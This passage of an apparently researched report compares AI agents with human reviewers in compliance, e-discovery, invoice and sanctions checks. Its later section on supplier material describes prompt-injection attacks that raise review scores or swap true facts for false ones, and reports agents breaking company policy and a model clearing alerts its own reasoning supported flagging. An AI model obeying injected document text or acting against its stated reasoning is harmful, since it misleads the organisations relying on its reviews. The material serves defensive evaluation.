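However, someone first has to turn the supplier's contract, certificate and emails into a table of facts, and DGF-Bench doesn't measure the cost or accuracy of that work. A language model might be most valuable for that step. Canale suggests an experiment comparing tables with original documents, and executable rules with policies in ordinary prose, while making sure the agent could still find every fact it needs. He hasn't run it, so DGF-Bench can't show how much a model would contribute.

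One author designed the benchmark's cases, rules and scoring, and he argues for replacing human reviewers. An agent would get full marks for following an unwise rule and fail for questioning it. No human reviewers attempted the same files, so nobody knows whether a competent team would beat Gemini's 94.98%. Human reviewers might well do badly under a rule that rejects a quotation for listing two fields in the wrong order.

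### Policies written in ordinary language

Few companies write their policies as code. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), of Fujitsu's research arm, tested a way of combining a language model with formal rules. They applied 95 guidelines from one company's internal playbook on non-disclosure agreements to five actual agreements, which gave 475 decisions. The company's legal team supplied or checked the reference decisions.

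PolicyGuard first turns each guideline into a logical rule and a set of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the policy lets an agreement treat spoken information as confidential only if the agreement requires written confirmation within ten days. The questions would be whether the agreement covers spoken information, whether it requires written confirmation and whether the deadline is ten days or less. A language model finds the relevant clause and answers each question with evidence. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then applies the rule to decide whether the agreement complies. If the clause allows 30 days, the model answers no to the last question and the software flags the agreement.

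Malik and his co-authors compared this with giving the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the guideline and the whole agreement and asking for a decision. The model on its own was right 75.8% of the time, while a reviewer who flagged nothing would have been right 86.5% of the time. The model flagged far too much, and on the agreement where it did worst, fewer than one in five of its flags were correct. Asking it to reason step by step, or in the style of a lawyer, didn't help.

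PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time. Across the five agreements, its precision ranged from 47.9% to 83.8% and its recall from 66.0% to 96.2%. It missed about a third of the problems in the agreement with the lowest recall. That agreement broke only five of the 95 guidelines, so one or two errors could change its figures a lot.

PolicyGuard was also more consistent. Over ten runs, the model on its own averaged 76.1% accuracy but made the correct decision every time in only 69.1% of cases. PolicyGuard averaged 93.4% and was correct every time in 92.1% of cases. Confining the model to narrow questions seems to make its decisions vary less between runs.

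Adding a clearer version of each rule to the model's instructions, without any rule engine, raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from expressing the policy more precisely rather than from formal logic. A company could clarify its rules this way without buying anything, and its human reviewers would probably benefit too.

A newer, stronger model than GPT-4.1 narrowed the gap. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the agreements, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85.0% of the time when it worked from the raw policy in Anthropic's Cowork product. PolicyGuard with an older Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, was right 87.1% of the time, a difference of about three decisions out of 160. All the guidelines come from one company, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the documents are confidential. Fujitsu's researchers built the system they were testing, and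 they intend it as a first pass for human lawyers.

Company policies change, so a model may have to apply one it hasn't seen. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han and Kang (2026) studied a mid-sized Korean model that had to choose an action under a written policy, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, escalating or refusing. It was right about 94% of the time on policies like those in its training. On 300 cases under unfamiliar policies, reasoning before answering raised its accuracy by about 17 percentage points when it gave its decision as a single word-like token. Its performance under a company's current policy may therefore not predict how well it will apply a new one.

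A perfect score in a Quebec study deserves much less weight. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent built to check texts against 13 legal instruments, including Canadian privacy law and the Paris Agreement. The agent classified all 15 test texts correctly, but a language model had written them as statements by invented governments, and the violations were hard to miss. In one text, a government threatens cyberattacks and promises to publish diplomats' personal data, which a model could recognise as unlawful without consulting any of the instruments.

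The agent barely consulted the laws in its collection. It searched the collection once, with the question "what are the key points of this document?", and used the same summary of the three best matches for every text. It never looked up the provisions that a particular text might violate. The researchers didn't test the agent without the summary, so they can't tell whether the law made any difference.

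Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that they labelled the texts themselves, and they calculate that 15 correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true accuracy of only 80%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent rated every text either at 0.05 or below or at 0.88 or above, so the test provides no evidence about borderline cases, where a company would most want help.

### Results with stronger models

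The best evidence on newer and stronger models comes from *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its 240 tasks cover tax, procurement, cybersecurity, software policy, a database program and games. In each task, an agent has to find the facts in several files, work out which rules apply and answer a question. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the scenarios from real rule documents, and human experts checked and solved each one.

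The best of the 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 55.29 out of 100 when it had to find the rules itself and 60.43 when it received the correct rules. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right answer's score depends on how another model rates its reasoning, so the share of right answers may be higher than these scores. The rating model agreed fairly well with human scorers, though less well than the humans agreed with each other.

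GPT-6.1-Sol scored 85.89 on tax but only 26.92 on procurement, or 43.14 when it received the procurement rules. The low procurement scores may not show how well an agent would review suppliers, because the rules come from the Open Contracting Data Standard, which sets out how to publish data on public contracts. They have little in common with a rule such as "no approval without a signed agreement".

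DeepSeek v4.1 Flash was tested on both DGF-Bench and RuleTrek. It made the right decision at 95.2% of Canale's gates but scored 50.06 in RuleTrek, or 56.39 with the rules supplied. The scoring differs too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the difficulty lies in collecting facts from several files. Canale gave the agents the facts already collected in a table.

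Scores also fell as the number of rules grew, from an average of 76.5 across all 11 models on tasks with three rules or fewer to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. An agent that does well in a demonstration on a simple file may therefore do badly on a complicated one.

In more than half of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures, the first decisive error was choosing the wrong rules, even though the agent had the relevant evidence. Yet supplying the right rules raised its score by only five points, perhaps because an agent that gets past the first error often makes another one later. In a game scenario, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule that a magical protection disappears after one use, but kept treating the protection as active after it had been used. A reviewer would make the same mistake by applying a one-time waiver to two purchases.

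Finding the right rule is easier when the policy is short. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) tested search software on a lending policy, and the software ranked the correct section first for 26 of 28 questions, which covered only nine sections. The complete system was tested on just one applicant and leaves the lending decision to a person, so the result shows little about whether an agent would apply the section correctly.

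Agents also break policies they were able to read. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains 41 tasks for agents that can change a company's data. In one, a customer's ticket claims that the company has approved a 20% credit, but the staff's own record shows that they refused it. Some tasks have a "safe twin" that looks the same, except that the staff did approve the credit, so an agent that refuses everything fails the twin. Every model committed at least one violation, and the worst, Kimi K3, committed one in 55% of the runs in which it gave an answer.

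Reviews that involve several roles and a large rulebook are even harder. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates work in American health care, where an insurer often has to approve a treatment before it will pay. The agent works from a handbook of 1,290 documents. In the insurer's tasks, it checks the request against the plan's policy, takes it through nurse and physician reviews, and issues a decision. It can't undo a step once it has passed the case on.

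The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of all tasks. On the insurer's reviews it completed 41.3% and was fairly consistent, completing ten of the 25 tasks on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 12 of those 25 tasks at least once but only three every time. The test dates from May 2026 and both models have since been overtaken, so newer ones may do better. Yuan and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model as a reviewer, so it is largely unknown how well the strongest current models do this kind of work.

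## How AI reviewers compare with human reviewers on real documents

Canale didn't test human reviewers alongside the agents. Lawyers have compared the two on real documents, because reading a company's emails for a lawsuit is slow and expensive. In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave published a widely reported comparison in which a generative AI tool found more of the relevant documents than a process that used a team of 24 people.

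### The Redgrave study

Redgrave took 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry's papers. The task was to decide which were responsive, meaning the company would have to hand them over in a lawsuit. A responsive document had to contain evidence that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling, a co-author of the study, explains in *Results Are In* that a mention of opioids or sales wasn't enough.

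The firm ran two processes on the same documents. In one, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity, and the tool labelled every document. In the other, an older Relativity machine-learning program chose which documents junior contract lawyers would review first, and learned from their decisions as they worked. Cimplifi, which supplied the contract lawyers, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that they didn't know they were part of a study. This makes the result more believable, because people who know they are being tested may take more care than usual.

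An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's answers and found 73 responsive ones. His decisions were the reference for both processes. The percentages and ranges below come from Cormack and Grossman (2026), *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, and the counts are calculated from the percentages.

| In the expert's sample | Generative tool | Older software with contract lawyers |
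|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Documents wrongly flagged | About 160 | About 73 |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Lawyers' time for the whole set | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The confidence intervals are wide because the sample contained only 73 responsive documents. The two recall intervals still don't overlap, so the gap in recall is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The precision intervals do overlap, so it is less certain that the tool was the less precise of the two.

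The contract team had found 100% of the responsive documents, according to its own quality check. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, explains why the check was so wrong. (TAR, or technology-assisted review, is the legal profession's name for review with machine learning.) The standard check samples the documents that the process has set aside and looks for responsive ones. But if a lawyer wrongly rejects a document, that document drops out and the program also learns to rank similar ones lower. The check cannot detect this kind of mistake. A company comparing an agent with its current reviewers may therefore overestimate how good those reviewers are.

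The expert made mistakes as well. Redgrave later showed him the tool's reasoning for 151 documents that he had rejected and the tool had flagged. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. If those ten changes were right, he had missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Keeling takes this as a sign that the tool can help an expert catch what he overlooked. Cameron points out that nobody tried to talk the expert out of his "responsive" decisions, and that no second expert judged whether the tool had corrected him or merely persuaded him.

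### The objection that the two processes did different tasks

Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, of the University of Waterloo, reanalysed the study using data that Redgrave gave them. They argue that the two recall figures can't be compared. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the software picked it out and a contract lawyer then agreed that it was responsive. Documents that the generative tool flagged counted as found without a lawyer's review.

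On the same task, the generative tool's recall was 88% and the older software's was 97.2% when neither had a human filter. When the contract lawyers had the final say over both, recall fell to 59.5% for the generative tool and 64% for the older software.

Neither result shows much advantage for the older software. The contract lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no tool whose output passed through them could score much above 64%, and their review would have hidden most of any real difference between the tools. The 97.2% is also less impressive because the software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Most of those were irrelevant, and Cormack and Grossman accept that handing them all over would probably be disproportionate.

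Their better evidence comes from S-CAL, a method that learns from lawyers' decisions on a sample of 2,000 documents and then labels the rest without a human filter. S-CAL roughly matched the generative tool, and it took eight seconds to train and run on an ordinary computer once the documents were in numerical form. But someone still has to make the 2,000 decisions. At the contract team's pace, that would take between 50 and 65 hours, which is more than the 18 hours the generative tool needed but far less than 1,123.

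Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL, so they have a stake in the result. They have also been arguing with Keeling for years. Grossman (2011) presented evidence that having people read every document is not a gold standard. In 2020, Keeling and others published data suggesting that human review significantly improves the results, and Cormack and Grossman said the article contained a material error. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues denied this in *Humans Against the Machines*.

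The other side has interests too. Keeling's account of the new study appeared on Relativity's website before the reanalysis, so it doesn't address the criticism. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant, but it was already selling Relativity's generative tool in October 2025, as Austin reported on the blog eDiscovery Today.

Redgrave's figures still seem sound as a comparison of two whole processes. A company that had used the tool in place of the contract team would have found more of the responsive documents, handed over more irrelevant ones and saved over 1,000 hours of work. But the study doesn't show that generative AI is better than older machine learning, which might have done as well without the contract lawyers' filter.

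It also covers only one case, one team and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The press has written a great deal about the opioid lawsuits, so a model may do worse on a dispute not covered in its training data. The cost comparison is incomplete because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use its subscription covers or what it charges beyond that.

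In the American case *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, a party objected to LinkedIn's use of the same Relativity tool. The magistrate judge applied the ordinary test of whether the review was reasonable and proportionate, and declined to dictate how a party uses the technology unless someone shows a specific deficiency, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). Grossman thinks the profession has moved too fast. In Legal IT Insider's *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, she says it adopted these tools without first validating them independently, although it had done so for the older ones.

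### How much reviewers disagree with each other

Cormack and Grossman also object that the expert's decisions are one person's opinion, and competent reviewers often disagree about which documents matter. This objection applies to almost any comparison between people and software.

Overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, measures how much two reviewers agree. It is the number of documents both reviewers flagged, divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. If two lawyers read the same 100 emails and each flags ten, with five flagged by both, they have flagged 15 different emails between them. Their overlap is 5 out of 15, or 0.33.

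These two lawyers gave the same answer on 90 of the 100 emails, but 85 of those were emails that neither flagged. If either lawyer's answers were the reference decisions, the other would get only 50% for recall and 50% for precision, even if both were competent.

In the Redgrave sample, the expert flagged 73 documents and the contract process about 120, with 47 in common. That makes 146 different documents and an overlap of 0.322. Cormack and Grossman compare this with earlier studies:

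| Who judged the same documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Redgrave's expert and the contract lawyers | 0.322 |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative tool, broad setting | 0.275 |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative tool, strict setting | 0.421 |
| An original review for the US Department of Justice and two later teams | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| Retired analysts, compared in pairs | 0.295 and 0.350 |
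| A state archivist and the same archivist at another time | 0.602 to 0.806 |

The tool's broad setting, which produced the 87.7% recall, includes documents it rated marginal or marked as errors. The strict setting includes only documents it rated responsive or highly responsive. On the strict setting, the tool agreed with the expert more closely than the contract lawyers did. This is some evidence in the tool's favour, though the expert may have read the rules the same way as the lawyer who wrote the tool's instructions.

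When the archivist judged the same documents a second time, his decisions overlapped with his earlier ones by 0.602 for public records and 0.642 for restricted records. An agent that reproduced his second set of decisions perfectly would therefore appear to make many mistakes if an agency scored it against his first set. The agency would need to know how consistent its officials are before it could tell how many of the agent's apparent errors are real.

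### Legal invoices and contracts

Companies that hire law firms usually set billing rules, such as a ban on charging for clerical work or on lumping unrelated tasks into one entry, and someone has to check each invoice against them. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with lawyers and billing staff on this task. The researchers work for Onit, which sells legal software. They dealt with disagreement by using a panel of reviewers instead of a single expert.

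The study used 50 invoices with 492 line items. Some were real, with identifying details removed, and others were synthetic. Nine experienced reviewers went through all 50, and their consensus became the reference decision. Lawyers and other staff in a separate group each reviewed a random selection, using the same written billing rules as the models.

The models did better on every measure. The best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 92% on whether to approve or dispute a whole invoice, while experienced lawyers scored 72%. For individual line items, the researchers used the F-score, which combines recall and precision and is low if either is low. (The agent in the payroll example, with 75% recall and 60% precision, would have an F-score of about 67%.) Gemini scored 81%, and experienced lawyers, the best human group, scored 43%.

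The best of six models scored 81%, compared with an average of 43% for a group of people. The next-best model scored 64% and the worst 52%, so a company that picked a model without testing it first would probably have got a smaller, though still substantial, improvement.

The conditions also favoured the models. Whitehouse and colleagues refined the models' instructions through repeated trials, while the human reviewers had one attempt and couldn't revise their answers. The reviewers also had only the invoice and the billing rules, whereas in their normal jobs they would know why a law firm had done the work and what the client had agreed to in the past. A model connected to the company's records might benefit from that information too, but the study didn't test this.

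The panel's consensus was more consistent than its members' individual judgments. Whitehouse and colleagues report strong agreement on line items, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.832. Alpha measures how consistent a group's combined answer is, and it rises as the group gets bigger. With nine reviewers, 0.832 implies an average correlation of only about 0.35 between any two of them. The panel's kappa on the reasons for disputing an item was 0.331, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So even a panel member reviewing alone might have scored well below 100% against the consensus.

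The researchers also asked the human reviewers whether they would dispute each invoice in practice, given factors such as the relationship with the law firm. This changed about 20% of their decisions and raised their average agreement with the panel from 72% to 78%. Some apparent errors under the stricter scoring were therefore useful discretion, but the human reviewers still agreed with the panel less often than the models did.

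Human review cost between $4.17 and $4.47 per invoice and took three to five minutes, while the models cost at most 13 cents and took 4 to 21 seconds. These figures compare people's wages with the cost of running a model, and don't include the work of writing its instructions and checking its output. All six models are now well out of date, so the gap might be wider with a current one.

In 2024, some of the same researchers reported that language models reviewed contracts about as accurately as lawyers, and much faster and more cheaply. GPT-4.1 did poorly when it worked alone in the Fujitsu test on non-disclosure agreements, which is a reason for caution, though that test didn't compare it with human reviewers.

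### Sanctions and money-laundering alerts

Banks make bigger claims for AI agents than law firms do, but much of the published evidence compares the agents with rules or other software, not with human analysts. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the most careful recent test. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, fixed his hypotheses and methods before running the models.

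Huyut studied the first check on a sanctions alert. Screening software compares customers' names with lists of people under sanctions and raises an alert if a name is close enough. An analyst then either clears the alert or escalates it to an investigator. Huyut took 7,103 entries from the British and EU lists and invented 12,200 customers, including 1,200 who were people on the lists with small variations in their names or dates of birth. The policy allowed an alert to be cleared only on clear evidence that the customer was somebody else, and a small discrepancy in a date or a different spelling didn't count as clear evidence.

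One study compared three models with a rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted. For every 1,000 customers screened, the rule sent 24.4 innocent people to an investigator, and the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. The models did better because, unlike the rule, they could distinguish between similar surnames.

But the models also cleared some people who were on the lists. In the corrected results, they missed between 1.6% and 2.2% of these people and the rule missed nobody, so all three models failed the safety test Huyut had set in advance. The first results had looked acceptable because the rule had missed 1.8% and the models between 1.5% and 2.2%. Huyut then found that his program had given 21 of the listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the list, and he excluded them. He noticed the mistake only because the rule should have had a perfect score. A simple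 rule is therefore useful in any test like this, even if nobody intends to use it.

The models went wrong in different ways. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, which the policy expressly forbade. Gemma's errors mostly came from treating variants of the same name as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly described the name and date as compatible but cleared the alert anyway. Someone who read only Qwen's reasons would have thought it had done the job properly.

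Even more listed people never reached the models. The basic name-matching software raised an alert for only 69% of the 200 whose Arabic names were in Turkish spelling, so no reviewer, human or software, saw the other 62. As with Starling's incomplete screening, a better agent would not have helped.

Evidence on money-laundering alerts is more limited. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three full-time analysts used it on live alerts for a month, and over 89% of the alerts were worth pursuing, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules. The analysts said the written explanations made triage easier. But the language model only wrote those explanations, so the improvement is little evidence of whether it could replace the analysts. The share of good alerts also doesn't measure how many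 mules the system missed.

A system's overall score can hide how little its language model contributes. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) examined an agent system for monitoring cryptocurrency transfers and reports that it flagged seven of 20 difficult laundering cases. Six of those flags came from an override outside the model's own judgment, and the model working alone flagged one case. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) see the main benefit of language models in gathering evidence and explaining alerts for investigators, who remain accountable for the outcome.

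Easy test cases can make a system look better than it is. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) tested an agent that searches the web for bad news about a bank's customers. The high-risk names were politicians and people on sanctions or regulators' lists, and the clean names came from academic sources. Telling a sanctioned businessman from a professor is much easier than deciding whether a builder with one old fraud allegation should get an account.

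### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the people and the agent should do the same task with the same files, policy and chance to practise, and either both or neither should have someone checking their answers. Relativity advertises that senior reviewers overturned 7.9% of its tool's decisions and 16.4% of human ones, but the two figures come from different cases. The company calls the cases nearly identical, but a slightly easier case or more lenient senior reviewers could account for some of the difference.

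Whoever sets the reference decisions shouldn't know which answers came from the agent. Redgrave's expert didn't know this when he first read the sample, but he did when he reviewed the 151 documents again with the tool's reasoning. Cameron suggests repeating that second review in both directions, with another expert judging the changes. An organisation could do this by mixing the agent's disputed decisions with those of its staff and removing anything that shows who made them.

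The comparison also needs several human reviewers, because one person may be unusually good or bad, or may happen to read the policy the way the expert does. With several, the organisation can see how much its staff disagree. If two experienced reviewers have an overlap of 0.35, an agent that has the same overlap with each of them is doing about as well as they are, even if its recall and precision look poor.

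The files used to test an AI reviewer should contain real problems about as often as the organisation's own files do. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with three researchers choosing studies for medical reviews. In a test set of 800 records, about a third belonged in the reviews. GPT-4o had 91% recall and 82% precision on this set, while the researchers had between 72% and 78% recall and about 90% precision. But only about 0.2% of the full set of 119,691 records belonged, and the precision of the models tested on it fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%.

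The researchers would have had this problem too. On the small set, GPT-4o wrongly included about 10% of the unsuitable records, and one of the researchers about 4%. At those rates, GPT-4o would pass on around 12,400 unsuitable records from the full set and the researcher around 4,500. The difference hardly mattered in the test, but on the full set it would leave someone with nearly 8,000 more papers to read.

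Finally, an organisation has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because that may determine which reviewer is better. In the Redgrave sample, the generative tool missed nine responsive documents and wrongly flagged about 160, while the older process missed 26 and wrongly flagged about 73. The tool therefore avoided 17 misses but added about 87 false flags. Leaving aside the cost of the lawyers' time, it is the better choice if missing a document is more than about five times as bad as flagging one wrongly. A company that fears a penalty for withholding evidence might well accept that ratio, but a company whose files are full of trade secrets might not.

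The same calculation gives a worse result in Huyut's test. Compared with the rule, Gemma spared 291 innocent customers an investigation but cleared 17 people who were under sanctions, or about one for every 17 customers spared. A real bank has far fewer sanctioned customers than Huyut's invented one, so it would avoid many more investigations for each sanctioned person it missed. It would still have to decide how many avoided investigations justify one breach of sanctions law, which recall and precision don't measure.

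## Supplier material written to influence the reviewer

The payroll supplier could influence the agent in three ways. It could put an instruction to the agent in the file (prompt injection). It could word its answers in a style that language models favour, perhaps without knowing it. Or it could submit false evidence, such as a forged security certificate. Human reviewers have always faced polished prose and forged certificates. Prompt injection is mostly a problem for software, because a person who reads a contract and finds an order to approve the purchase is more likely to become suspicious than to obey it.

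### Why a model may obey a document

A rule engine keeps its rules separate from its data, so if a supplier types a command into the address field, the engine stores it as an address. A language model, however, receives the organisation's instructions and the supplier's document together, as text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) explains that someone who controls the document can therefore add their own task, which the model may carry out instead of the intended one. Developers can label the instructions and the document and train the model to respect the labels, but the model learns only a tendency to do so, which can fail.

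Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in the file wouldn't solve this, because a contract consists largely of instructions to the parties, and the agent has to understand them. It also has to act on some of the text, for example by opening an annex when a clause refers to it.

Models that follow instructions well may be easier to manipulate. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found three models that barely reacted to injected text. The same models gave scores that weren't on the review form in 56% to 70% of their reviews, so the injected text seems to have had little effect because they were poor at following instructions in general.

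### How far injected instructions move a score

Most measurements of this influence come from the review of scientific papers, where some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had given 43% of the papers a positive score. GPT-5-mini rated 54% as acceptable without a hidden instruction and 100% with a favourable one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 94% to 100% because it had already accepted nearly every paper. With an unfavourable instruction, both models' acceptance rates fell to 0%.

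*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. For the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the study counted how many scores rose after a hidden instruction was added. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results across the three conferences.

| Model and release date | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
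|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 75–77% | 65–71% |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 10–20% | 7–8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 74–79% | 63–71% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models resisted the hidden instruction much better than its older ones, but the newest model in the table did about as badly as the Gemini model from a year before. A buyer therefore can't assume that a recent model is resistant. Canale's repeat runs also showed that scores can vary on the same text, so some of the small rises for GPT-5.4 and Claude may not have been caused by the instruction.

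GPT-5 mini accepted every paper in Keuper's test, but only 10% to 20% of its low scores rose in Li's. A third study, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), tested the same model on 1,441 papers. General instructions had only minor effects, but more specific ones substantially changed its ratings and the weaknesses it listed. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, while Keuper gave it only a short description of the task. The attacks also differed, so it's unclear how much the examples helped. Still, a model's resistance seems to depend heavily on the set-up around it, so a company needs to test the whole system it plans to use.

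Other kinds of marking have the same weakness. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), injected text raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when the grading instructions contained no protection against it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the same threat in grant applications and proposes a defence, but doesn't measure either.

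### From papers to supplier files

Scoring a paper is an overall judgment, which a general request for kindness can shift. The payroll decision depends on whether a signed data-processing agreement exists, so to get a false approval, the supplier would have to make the agent record a wrong fact or leave out a finding.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on a task much closer to supplier review, converting industrial documents such as supplier quotes, safety data sheets and customs papers into structured records. Injected text succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 62.8% of those with supplier quotes. In half of the trials, though, the researchers added the text to the model's instructions, which a supplier normally can't change. When the text was in the document, it succeeded 57.0% of the time.

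Injected instructions succeeded in more than 80% of trials against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model. Instructions to abandon the task or change the output format almost always failed against the Claude model. But instructions to replace a true fact with a false one succeeded in 45% of trials against it and in every trial against GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that such requests look like ordinary corrections, which models often have good reason to accept.

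The 45% figure may be too high. Software judged whether each attack succeeded by searching the output for telltale text, so it may have counted cases where the model mentioned the false value without adopting it. The files were also synthetic. Still, changing a fact was the most successful attack in all six document tasks, and it would defeat the payroll review.

Suppliers also have different incentives from authors. A supplier caught trying to influence the reviewer can lose the contract and face a lawsuit, so it may be more cautious than an author. But a contract can be worth millions, and a supplier that submits many files can learn from the refusals. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers.

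Little is known about how often suppliers write material to influence AI reviewers. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) reports few documented examples in contracts. In litigation, a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who had hidden a command to the court's AI system in a petition, according to Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections*, and a Connecticut court sanctioned a litigant without a lawyer for hiding instructions to AI, according to LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026).

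The best count of hidden text comes from job applications. Zhang and colleagues checked 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that took part in the study, and their software flagged about 1% for hidden text. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text listed skills or described experience, without any instructions, and was placed so that software would find it and people wouldn't. Some of these résumés dated from 2019, when the text was probably aimed at ordinary keyword searches. If suppliers behave like job applicants, they may hide claims about themselves more often than instructions to the reviewer.

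### Wording that models favour

A supplier can also gain an advantage by having a language model write its answers. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that, for products, the models chose the machine-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time.

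Żatuchin then tested whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The difference was about two percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. So a supplier may not need to know which model the buyer uses, because models also favor text written by other models.

The models in this experiment are old, and picking the more attractive of two descriptions isn't the same as applying a policy. People sometimes prefer machine-written text too. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an early version of the study, human judges chose GPT-4's abstract over the human one 167 times out of 255. Machine-written text may sometimes just be clearer. But clear writing doesn't make a supplier's data any safer, so an agent that is supposed to judge data protection is biased if it favors the clearer description.

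The preference would matter most where the policy leaves room for judgment, such as when an agent decides whether a supplier's security answers are "adequate" or which of two offers is better. Scotland's public procurement guidance, Procurement Journey, includes an AI-written answer from an imaginary catering company that sounds reasonable but gives no substantive detail on how the company would deliver the service. Style has less influence on the decision if the policy requires specifics, such as who will restore the payroll data and within how many hours.

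The buyer can also reduce the effect by comparing answers in a common format. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and others in which rewriting two answers in the same style reduced models' preference for their own output, a related bias, by a third to a half. The buyer can also easily present competing offers in both orders. In a typical run of Laurito's experiment, the model's choice depended only on the order for about 40% of the items.

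### False evidence

In 2025 the construction firm Exdrog submitted the lowest bid, 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million), to maintain roads in southern Poland. The price was so low that the firm had to justify it, and it sent a 280-page explanation. Part of the explanation was AI-generated and cited legal sources that didn't exist. The Notes from Poland article *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025) calls these sources court cases, while Global Construction Review's *Contractor's road job bid thrown out over AI hallucinations* calls them tax documents.

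The road authority had already decided to award Exdrog the contract. Rival bidders found the false references and appealed, and Poland's National Appeals Chamber excluded the firm. The chamber found that Exdrog had misled the authority by failing to check the text, which it considered an oversight rather than deliberate fraud.

The people who decided on the award therefore either missed the false references or didn't act on them. The rivals had a reason to read 280 pages closely and a right to appeal. A private company buying payroll software usually has no such readers because competitors never see the file, so a fabricated audit report could go unnoticed for years. There seems to be no public count of how often suppliers submit fabricated certificates or compliance reports, perhaps partly because few are detected.

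Testing whether a machine wrote the evidence wouldn't help much, because suppliers may use a model to draft accurate questionnaire answers and can lie without one. In guidance from March 2024, the UK government asked bidders to disclose their use of AI and told public buyers to check further whether bidders who used it could do the work, according to Bird & Bird's *Use of AI in public tenders*. These checks are more useful than the disclosure, and they make sense for every bidder.

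### What the defences stop

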